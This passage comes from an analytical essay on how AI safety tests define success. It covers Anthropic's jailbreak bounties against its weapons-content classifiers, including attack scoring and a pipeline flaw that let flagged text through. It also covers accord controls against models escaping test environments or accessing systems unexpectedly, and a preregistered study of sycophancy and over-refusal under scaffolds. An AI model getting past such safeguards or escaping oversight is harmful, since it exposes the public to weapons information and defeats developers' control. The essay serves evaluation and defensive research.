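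President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that restored government review of the most capable models before release but made it voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Even a full set of reports under Biden's order would have been as hard to interpret as California's incident counts, since a developer might have reported more flaws just because its red team was more thorough.

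In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, which is much the same as red-teaming. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Those that sign the code must state how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they judge them acceptable. That is a pass mark for models, but each developer writes its own, and the code does not set a common number of successful attacks at which a model fails, so two companies could get the same red-team result and reach opposite verdicts without breaking the code.

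A requirement to test also means little unless people agree on what the test involves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found that the purpose of an exercise was often vague. Organisations also differed in what they tested, who did the testing, how much time and money the testers had, and what happened to the findings. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming was useful, but concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater".

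Practitioners shared some of these doubts a year later. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, says that many questions about how to run such exercises remain open and that some scepticism about whether they work is healthy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts are still too narrow because they look for technical weaknesses in a model and neglect the system around it.

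There are reasonable arguments for leaving out the pass mark. Red teams are supposed to find problems that nobody predicted, and a pass mark rewards a developer for hiring a weak team. If a law required that testers fail to break a model in 100 hours, the cheapest way to comply would be to pay for 100 hours of poor attacks. A regulator can address this by including the testers' ability in the criterion. For example, it could plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system and accept a clean result only from a team that found at least eight.

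### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the voluntary, two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports. An auditor could test the controls by red-teaming, but could also rely on documents and interviews.

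The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced several, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
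| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Every commitment in the table is an output rather than a measure of success, and neither the accord nor the December announcement appears to include such a measure. All six companies could meet all five commitments while their models kept escaping from test environments as often as before. The auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, but no published target defines "work", and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

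Companies could still derive a target from the minimum standards. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company could turn that into a share of unauthorised attempts that its monitoring must catch. The standards are due a month after the auditors are hired. This order could improve the standards if the auditors comment on the drafts, but it also gives each company time to learn how its controls perform before it decides what the minimum is.

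The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do under New York City's hiring law. The auditors report to a committee of each company's board.

### A test with a defined failure

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check what a user types and what Claude writes, and block material on restricted subjects such as chemical weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably works on the vast majority of queries in a domain and obtains highly detailed, specific harmful information. They focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need dependable help with most of the many steps in making a weapon.

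The test of an early version used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Answers from a model without safeguards formed the basis of a scoring guide, which another AI model used to score each answer that testers submitted. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all ten questions. Testers could earn up to $15,000 depending on how many questions they answered, so the rule for failure was set before they began.

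Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and count 183 of those invited as active. The testers submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second test to the public, with different questions and a different result. The figures below come from Sharma and colleagues and from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post about both tests.

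| | Invited bounty | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Largest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Answered every question | None of 113 reports | 4 participants |
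| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline |

Both results depended on judgements about what counted. In the public test, Anthropic ruled that two of the four successful participants had not met its contest guidelines for a universal jailbreak and that a third was borderline. A stricter judge could have counted four failures of the safeguard instead of one. The ruling on the borderline participant was reasonable, because that participant had needed to feed in parts of the last answer, but Anthropic was judging a test of its own safeguard.

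A similar question arose in the invited bounty, when one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced its success to an error in how they had connected the classifiers to Claude, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. They disclosed the episode but did not count it. Excluding it is fair if the bounty tested only the classifiers, but if it tested the whole system, which is what a real attacker would face, the safeguard failed. A criterion written in advance should therefore specify whether it covers the classifiers or the whole system.

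The result also depended on how many questions a report had to answer. The definition refers to the "vast majority" of queries, but the test required all ten. Nine reports answered at least seven questions with at least half the detail, so the same bounty would have produced nine failures if Anthropic had counted seven out of ten as a vast majority. Sharma and colleagues reply that the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. When they required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report answered more than five questions. This supports their conclusion, but it also shows that the score had a construct validity problem.

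Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a simplified model of a long scientific process. Their best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this treats each step as a separate draw. A real attacker could retry a failed step or look up the missing part elsewhere, so Willison's objection still partly holds.

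The choice of questions also mattered. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest, so a bounty with ten easy questions might have ended differently. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

A safeguard can also pass a robustness test by refusing almost everything. The version in the invited bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not sensibly have deployed it. For a later version, the team stated limits on false alarms. They adjusted the classifiers to catch as many attacks as possible without raising the refusal rate on one set of ordinary conversations by more than half a percentage point. The resulting system blocked more than 95% of a set of computer-generated attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone, and raised the refusal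 rate on a sample of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A criterion that limits both missed attacks and refusals is better than one that limits only one of them.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose that a safeguard fails on a share *p* of attempts and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability of no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, a statistician sets this probability at 5% and solves for *p*:

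(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 attempts would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty.

The same formula can help set a pass mark. Under the accord, an auditor might stage 300 break-in attempts, drawn at random from a long list, and require a company's monitoring to catch every one. Passing would be good evidence that the monitoring misses no more than 1% of attempts like those on the list. But monitoring that misses only 0.5% would pass just 22% of the time, because 0.995^300 is about 0.22. A fairer test would use more attempts and allow a few misses.

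In the first of Anthropic's bounties, testers found no universal jailbreaks in 4,720 hours of effort, which gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 4,720, or about one per 1,570 hours. At that rate, testers would find two or three in the 3,700 hours of the second bounty, which was public. They found one, or two with the borderline case. So the first result did not rule out the second, even if the safeguards were equally strong and the testers equally skilled.

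*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer version of the classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. By the same calculation, the upper bound is about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. This is looser than the bound from the first bounty because the testers spent fewer hours, so the absence of failures can't establish that the newer classifiers are stronger, though they may well be. Matching an undefended model's detail is also harder for an attacker than meeting the half-detail rule that Anthropic used for payments in 2025.

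All of these bounds assume that attempts are independent, an assumption that attackers' attempts don't meet. Someone who tries 300 variations on one bad idea tests the safeguard much less thoroughly than 300 people with different ideas. The 1% bound would be too optimistic for that person's attempts, because the effective number of trials is far smaller than 300.

Attackers also learn from failed attempts. In the public test, nobody cleared all the levels in the first five days, and then four participants did so in the last two. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been (2/7)^4, or under 1%. The timing could also reflect the time needed to work through eight levels, or extra effort after Anthropic announced its prizes on the third day. Still, the success rate in the first five days would have been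 a poor predictor of the rate in the last two.

A successful attack can also be copied. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, other people's attempts can succeed almost every time until the developer fixes the weakness. An average failure rate is a poor measure of this risk. Even if attempts were independent and only 1% succeeded, an attacker who made 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

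Anthropic argues that its public test was in some ways harder on the safeguard than real attacks would be. An automated grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could have investigated persistent attackers and closed gaps as they appeared. However, Sharma and colleagues concede that people with stronger incentives might find more powerful attacks. In its plans for 2026, Anthropic (2026) writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers keep adapting.

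### An automated attacker judged against the bounties

A clean red-team result is less informative when the attackers are less capable, so a developer has good reason to measure its red team as well as its safeguards. In a public roadmap of safety goals on February 19, 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that at least matched the collective ability of all its bounty participants. The company wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those participants, such as large teams backed by a state. It also said in advance that a report would assess whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

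Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The company had built an automated red-teaming system and tested it against human testers in the bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11. For each of the 24 pairings of eight bounty questions with three generations of classifiers, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

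This goal was more specific than the White House accord because it had a date, a comparison group and a test that the system could have failed. The comparison was also demanding in one respect. The best human answer in each pair could have come from a different person, so the system was competing with the strongest parts of many people's work.

But "more substantial in aggregate" left Anthropic room to decide afterwards what would count. It could mean beating the best submission on each question or finding a wider variety of weaknesses. If human testers found ten weaknesses in a classifier and the automated system found only the most serious one, the system would win under the first reading, but a company that relied on it alone would leave nine weaknesses open. The notice reports wins and ties without explaining how Anthropic scored them or how many distinct weaknesses each side found. The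 comparison also covered only biological weapons, although the goal had included chemical ones.

The 24 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because they consist of the same eight questions asked three times, and a method that works on one generation of classifiers may well work on the next. The upper bound on the share of similar pairs that the system would lose is about 12% if all 24 pairs are treated as independent, but 31% if only the eight questions are. Both figures also assume that the questions are a random sample of those that matter, which may not be true.

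Anthropic chose the test, ran it, judged the result and announced it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes that the company itself reports on whether it achieves its roadmap goals and says that falling short would "reflect poorly". That gives Anthropic a reason to take the goals seriously, but also to judge its own progress generously. Anthropic has promised a fuller post about the comparison. That post could clarify whether the people who built the automated system had already seen the human submissions, which would have given the system a head start.

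Anthropic could have used an outside judge without publishing dangerous details. Cunningham and colleagues thank Britain's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of the classifiers, so outsiders have already worked with these systems. Such a group could have received the human and automated findings, unlabeled and in random order, and graded them by a scoring rule that Anthropic had fixed in February.

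Even if the automated system won a well-judged comparison with the bounties, that would show only that Anthropic had a better tool for finding weaknesses. It would not show whether real attackers find fewer of them, which is the outcome that matters. If the system's findings really were more substantial, the bounties had missed serious weaknesses, and the clean results of earlier bounties deserve less confidence. To measure the benefit, Anthropic could use the system's findings to repair one copy of its classifiers and leave another unrepaired. It could then randomly assign new bounty participants to the two copies, without telling them which was which, and compare how many hours they needed to break each one.

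## A preregistered study of safety benchmarks

A benchmark has fixed test items and a scoring rule, so people can compare models on the same questions, whereas two red teams rarely run the same test. When developers release a new model, they often publish its benchmark scores for properties such as truthfulness and bias. They usually get these scores by putting each question directly to the model, but many products run the model inside a scaffold, which is software that might divide a task into parts, give the model tools, or have a second copy check the answer. A product may therefore behave differently from the bare model that the developer tested.

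*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much difference scaffolds make. Gringras, a doctor who did the study during a public health degree at Harvard, borrowed several methods from clinical trials and registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis on the Open Science Framework before collecting data. The paper describes preregistration as almost non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

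### Six models, three scaffolds and four benchmarks

The study used February 2026 versions of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- **ReAct** lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs, so this was a mild test compared with a product that searches the web.
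- **Multi-agent** adds a critic, a second copy of the model that looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements in a draft answer. The first copy can then revise the answer once.
- **Map-reduce** has the model split the question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one of these without seeing the original question, and a final call combines their answers.

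The four benchmarks have 2,617 items in total. BBQ consists of questions about short passages that mention social groups, and "unknown" is the right answer when the passage doesn't settle the question. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into one benchmark, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The sycophancy items measure how often a model resists agreeing with a user who has a strong opinion.

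Gringras tested six models on 2,617 items under four conditions, for a total of 62,808 evaluations. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, including 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from the wrong version of Gemini, and analysed the other 60,112. The table shows the share of safe answers when the models worked directly, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Benchmark | Safe answers, direct use | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
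|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce clearly lowered the overall score, by an amount equal to one extra unsafe answer per 14 questions. Gringras concluded that the other two scaffolds were equivalent to direct use.

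### How to show that nothing changed

An ordinary significance test checks whether chance could explain a difference. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that there is no difference, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Equivalence testing starts from the assumption that there is a difference large enough to matter, and requires evidence to rule it out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter. Gringras registered a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 2 points or more and one to rule out a rise of 2 points or more. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −2 and +2.

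The interval for ReAct ran from −1.19 to −0.30, and the interval for the multi-agent scaffold ran from −1.37 to −0.28. Both fit inside the margin, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct use. Neither interval includes zero, so both scaffolds probably lowered the score, but by too little to matter under the registered rule. For map-reduce on the sycophancy items, the interval ran from −1.54 to +2.07. It includes zero but extends just past the margin, so the result establishes neither a difference nor equivalence.

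These verdicts depend on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, neither ReAct nor the multi-agent scaffold would have passed. If Gringras had chosen the margin after seeing the intervals, a reader could reasonably have suspected Gringras of picking it to get the desired answer.

Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. No developer had agreed to base a decision on that margin, so it defined a negligible change for the study but wasn't a success criterion for any model or scaffold. A company that adopted it would also need to consider the model's starting score, because a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of unsafe answers, while a fall from 70% to 68% raises it by about 7%.

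Showing equivalence for a single product would take more items than most benchmarks have. With 500 items and a safety rate of 90%, the 90% interval for a difference would extend about 3 points either way if the two sets of answers were independent, so the test couldn't establish equivalence even if the two scores were identical. The developer would need at least 1,200 items, and considerably more to have a good chance of passing. Using the same items in both conditions, as Gringras did, usually reduces the number needed.

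### Averages that hid large changes

The multi-agent scaffold changed the overall score by less than a point because its losses on BBQ cancelled out its gains elsewhere. Without BBQ, the scaffold would have appeared to raise safety by about 2.3 points. On BBQ, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions that the passage left open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage answered. The most likely explanation is that the critic made the models too cautious, so that they answered "unknown" even when the passage gave the answer. That is a real fault, but a reader who saw a lower score on a bias benchmark would probably think the models had become more biased.

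Averaging across models hid even more variation. Map-reduce barely changed the overall sycophancy score, but the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average would be almost useless to a company that runs Opus in such a scaffold.

Gringras also estimated how reliably one composite score could rank models. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, estimates the share of variation in models' average scores that comes from consistent differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds used. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The calculation included only five models, too few to tell whether a composite would be worthless or very good. Gringras argues that developers shouldn't use such a score to decide whether to launch a model. Even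 a larger suite, with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds, is projected to raise the coefficient to only about 0.51.

### The same question in two formats

Most of the items were multiple choice, and map-reduce did worst on two of the multiple-choice benchmarks, so Gringras ran a further experiment in which five models answered 220 questions with and without the answer options. Gringras fixed the design before collecting the data but did not preregister it, and labeled the experiment exploratory.

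| Benchmark | With options | Without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifted scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, more than most scaffolds did. Part of the shift may come from the scoring, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while an AI model judged the open-ended ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring, so it doesn't show that models are safer when they answer freely.

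The study shows that a pass mark has to specify the test format. Suppose a company will only use a model that resists sycophancy at least 55% of the time. When the test gives answer options, GPT-5.2 passes with 57.1% and Opus 4.6 fails with 42.1%. When it doesn't, both pass, Opus 4.6 with 75.0% and GPT-5.2 with 60.0%.

Format also helps explain the map-reduce result. Gringras traced what the workers received and found that the answer options were almost always missing. In another test, Gringras restored the options for the workers on 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus answered 189 safely when used directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered less than half of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will still see the full drop, but the ordinary questions people ask a product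 don't come with answer options. For some models, much of the drop may therefore not carry over to real use.

### What registration caught and what it missed

Registering the scoring method mattered a great deal. The plan called for an AI judge to decide whether a model had refused a request. An earlier version of the paper used a keyword search instead, a departure that the registration made visible but didn't prevent. The current version returns to the registered method. Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings and found that the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, DeepSeek appeared to lose 14.2 points on one measure under the keyword search but gained 3.6 under the AI judge.

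The preregistration also recorded predictions that later failed. Gringras predicted that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA scores, but scores fell by 19.3 points under map-reduce. Gringras also predicted that the critic would make models refuse more harmless requests, but the refusal rate rose only from 30.9% to 32.0%, which chance could explain.

Some analysis choices remained open, so Gringras used a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices and reports all the results. The main curve had 18 combinations, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. ReAct had a significant effect in only 12, so a researcher free to pick one combination could have reported either result. Results for the multi-agent scaffold varied even more, with 74.2% of combinations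 in a broader curve showing a significant improvement in safety, although the main analysis found a slight fall. Gringras had registered a plan to run between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but the two curves covered 402 in total.

A specification curve can't reveal a mistake that all of its combinations share. In a side test of commercial agent software, a scoring program counted the word "I" at the start of some answers as a choice of option I. This helped create an apparent 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

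The study's most instructive failure was that its original registered plan labelled 500 factual questions as a test of sycophancy. They asked, for example, whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism (a standard component of language models), and included no user opinion for the model to flatter. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun, registered an addendum with 500 suitable questions, and kept the old ones to check whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall. Under map-reduce, Opus improved by 10.8 points on the old questions but fell by 16.8 on the real sycophancy questions. If nobody had noticed the error, a properly registered study could have reported that the scaffold made Opus less sycophantic.

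Preregistration can't prevent this kind of error, because a dated, public and precise plan can still test the wrong thing. As an easy safeguard, the researcher could show a sample of the items, without their labels, to two people outside the project before registering the plan and ask what each item tests. If they couldn't identify sycophancy, the researcher would know the items had a problem.

Gringras lists nine departures from the main registration, and later work resolved four of them. The other five include a replacement statistical model, a sixth AI model and a configuration error that halved the permitted length of scaffolded answers. A second registered experiment was supposed to use fresh questions, but all 600 of its questions also appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered tests on them. The paper therefore treats those results as descriptive. Gringras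 also had a conflict of interest, having built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus is excluded, the fall under map-reduce shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The mislabelled items were an unusually clear failure of construct validity, but many benchmarks give readers little help in checking what they measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The others may still measure something useful, but readers have to rely more on their creators' judgement. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating their exact counts as indicative.

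The study also found that 79% of the benchmarks score safety mainly or entirely as a pass or fail on each item. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those have a principled justification for their scale. A model that gives mildly rude answers can therefore get the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice.

A failure rate also says little about how often people will encounter the failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

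estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, hateful requests made up 0.14% of the total and sexual ones 5.93%. The paper's formula gives about 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 and about 900 unrefused sexual ones, roughly 130 times as many. (The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) A criterion would also need to include severity, because a single hateful answer may do more damage than many sexual ones.

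A safety score can also rise just because models become more capable. Gringras cites *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which found that safety scores correlate strongly with general capability. Suppose models that score 10 points higher on general tests typically score 8 points higher on a safety benchmark. If a developer's new model gains 10 points on the general tests and 9 on the safety benchmark, only 1 point of the safety gain needs an explanation other than capability. A developer who wants to credit the gain to a new safety method should therefore commit in advance to comparing the model with others of similar ability, or preferably with a copy trained without the method.

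### Guidance, a protocol and a reporting tool

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models. The agency released it on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, doesn't mention preregistration. In July, an alliance of ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, published guidance that builds on NIST's and still cites the January draft.

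The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), calls preregistration best practice for AI evaluations. It defines preregistration as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments before starting work on the model. The definition doesn't require a team to publish its plan, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether the team followed it.

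The guidance also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. This prevents evaluators from tuning a test until they get the result they want, but it makes the result less precise. A benchmark of 1,000 items would leave about 250 for the final test, and a score of 90% on those would have a standard error of nearly 2 points, as large as Gringras's margin. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help evaluators decide what score is good enough.

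PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, is more specific about timing. It has six phases. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then submit all of this to a repository that records the date. After that, they collect data, analyse it and draw conclusions. Their final report must explain every departure from the plan. The protocol lets evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data, which helps them catch errors but could also let them choose a more favourable method. The protocol also leaves the deployment decision until the last phase, so a company that wants its pass mark to be binding should write down the consequence of failure in the first phase, along with the success criteria.

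*Evaluation Cards* is a public tool that gathers scattered benchmark results into standard records after testing and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported results, so readers can rarely compare a developer's score with an independent one.

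The records have a field for a link to a preregistration, but it is empty for every benchmark in the collection. This may only mean that nobody has supplied the links. The tool mostly gathers what evaluators have already published and relies on separate registration systems for commitments made before a test, so even a complete card would not replace a dated plan.

### Committing to a secret criterion

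Publishing a plan isn't always safe. If a developer releases its test questions, future models may train on them and score well without being safer. A scoring rule for questions about biological weapons might help an attacker. A developer can keep such a document private and still prove when it was written by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that a standard formula such as SHA-256 calculates from the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code.

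The developer would go through four steps:

1. It writes the criterion, including the measure, the threshold and the consequence of failure, and adds a long random number to the end of the file.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it before the test, somewhere that records the date and that the developer can't edit.
3. It runs the test.
4. It gives the file to the public or to a trusted inspector, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

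The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. Suppose the file said only "the safeguard may miss at most 3 of 300 attacks". An outsider who guessed the wording could try every number from 0 to 300 and see which one produced the published hash. With a long random number in the file, there are far too many possibilities to try.

The method works because nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer who wanted to prepare a strict criterion and a lax one with the same hash would need about 2^128 attempts by brute force, which would take around 10^19 years at a trillion attempts per second.

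For its automated red-teaming goal, Anthropic could have published a hash in February of a detailed scoring rule for comparing the system's findings with those of the human testers. In October, an outside evaluator with clearance to see the rule could have used the hash to confirm that it hadn't changed.

A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but a dishonest developer could still cheat. It could publish ten hashes for ten thresholds and later reveal only the threshold it met. A registry could prevent this by accepting one numbered hash per test. The developer could also never reveal the file after a bad result, which a registry could discourage by listing every overdue file. Finally, the developer could run the test in secret before publishing its hash. To rule this out, an outsider would have to hold the test questions until the hash was published. Even with these safeguards,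 the criterion could be a bad one, because Gringras could have hashed the mislabelled sycophancy items and the hash would still have matched.

### Does registration hamper exploration?

Preregistration suits researchers who already know what to look for, but many of the worst AI failures may be ones that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they studied test only known risks in predefined ways, and just two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. They want more open-ended methods, which can reveal dangers that confirmatory tests miss. If journals and regulators accepted only registered results, evaluators might write even more tests of familiar problems, because those are the easiest to specify in advance.

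Gringras's study supports part of this objection. Its finding about question format, arguably its most useful result for people who write benchmarks, came from an experiment that was not in the registered plan. A researcher who kept strictly to that plan would have reported a 7.3-point fall and missed a likely reason for much of it.

The registration still allowed Gringras to run that experiment, but the paper had to label the result as exploratory, which tells readers to trust it less until someone repeats it. PREP-Eval likewise includes pilot tests and a stage for looking through the data for unexpected patterns. These examples suggest that researchers may explore freely but shouldn't present a pattern they found that way as a prediction they tested.

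Confirming such a pattern is also faster for benchmarks than for preregistered trials with people, because a model can answer hundreds of new questions in an afternoon. Someone could now register the prediction that removing the options raises sycophancy scores by at least 10 points, write new items, and have the same judge score both formats. The delay from registering first matters more when a danger is urgent. A red team that finds a way to get weapons instructions from a model should report it immediately, since a single working example proves that the weakness exists. Registration becomes useful once the developer says it has fixed the problem and needs to show how often the attack still works.

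## Randomised trials of AI assistance in biology

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, but a beginner using the model may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the reply, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. Some developers and researchers therefore run uplift trials to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. One group of people works with the model and another works without it, and uplift is the improvement that access to the model causes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the comparison group uses existing tools such as internet search, so the trial estimates what the model adds to them.

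The result helps a developer decide how to release the model. Ordinary protections may be enough if the trial shows little uplift, but the developer may need stronger safeguards first if it shows a lot.

### Novices in a laboratory

Most uplift trials ask participants for a written plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

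An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. The statistician used a public source of random numbers and registered the times of the draws in advance, so nobody could secretly redo the assignment. Participants and two coordinators who collected their samples knew the group assignments, but the investigators, the analysts and the staff who assessed the samples did not.

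The team registered its primary endpoint before the work began. It was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks, and anyone who dropped out counted as a failure.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Primary endpoint, P = 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Secondary outcome, P = 0.059 |
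| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Supporting analysis, P = 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. On the primary endpoint, four people in the AI arm and five in the arm without AI succeeded. The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant among all participants. Participants with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average.

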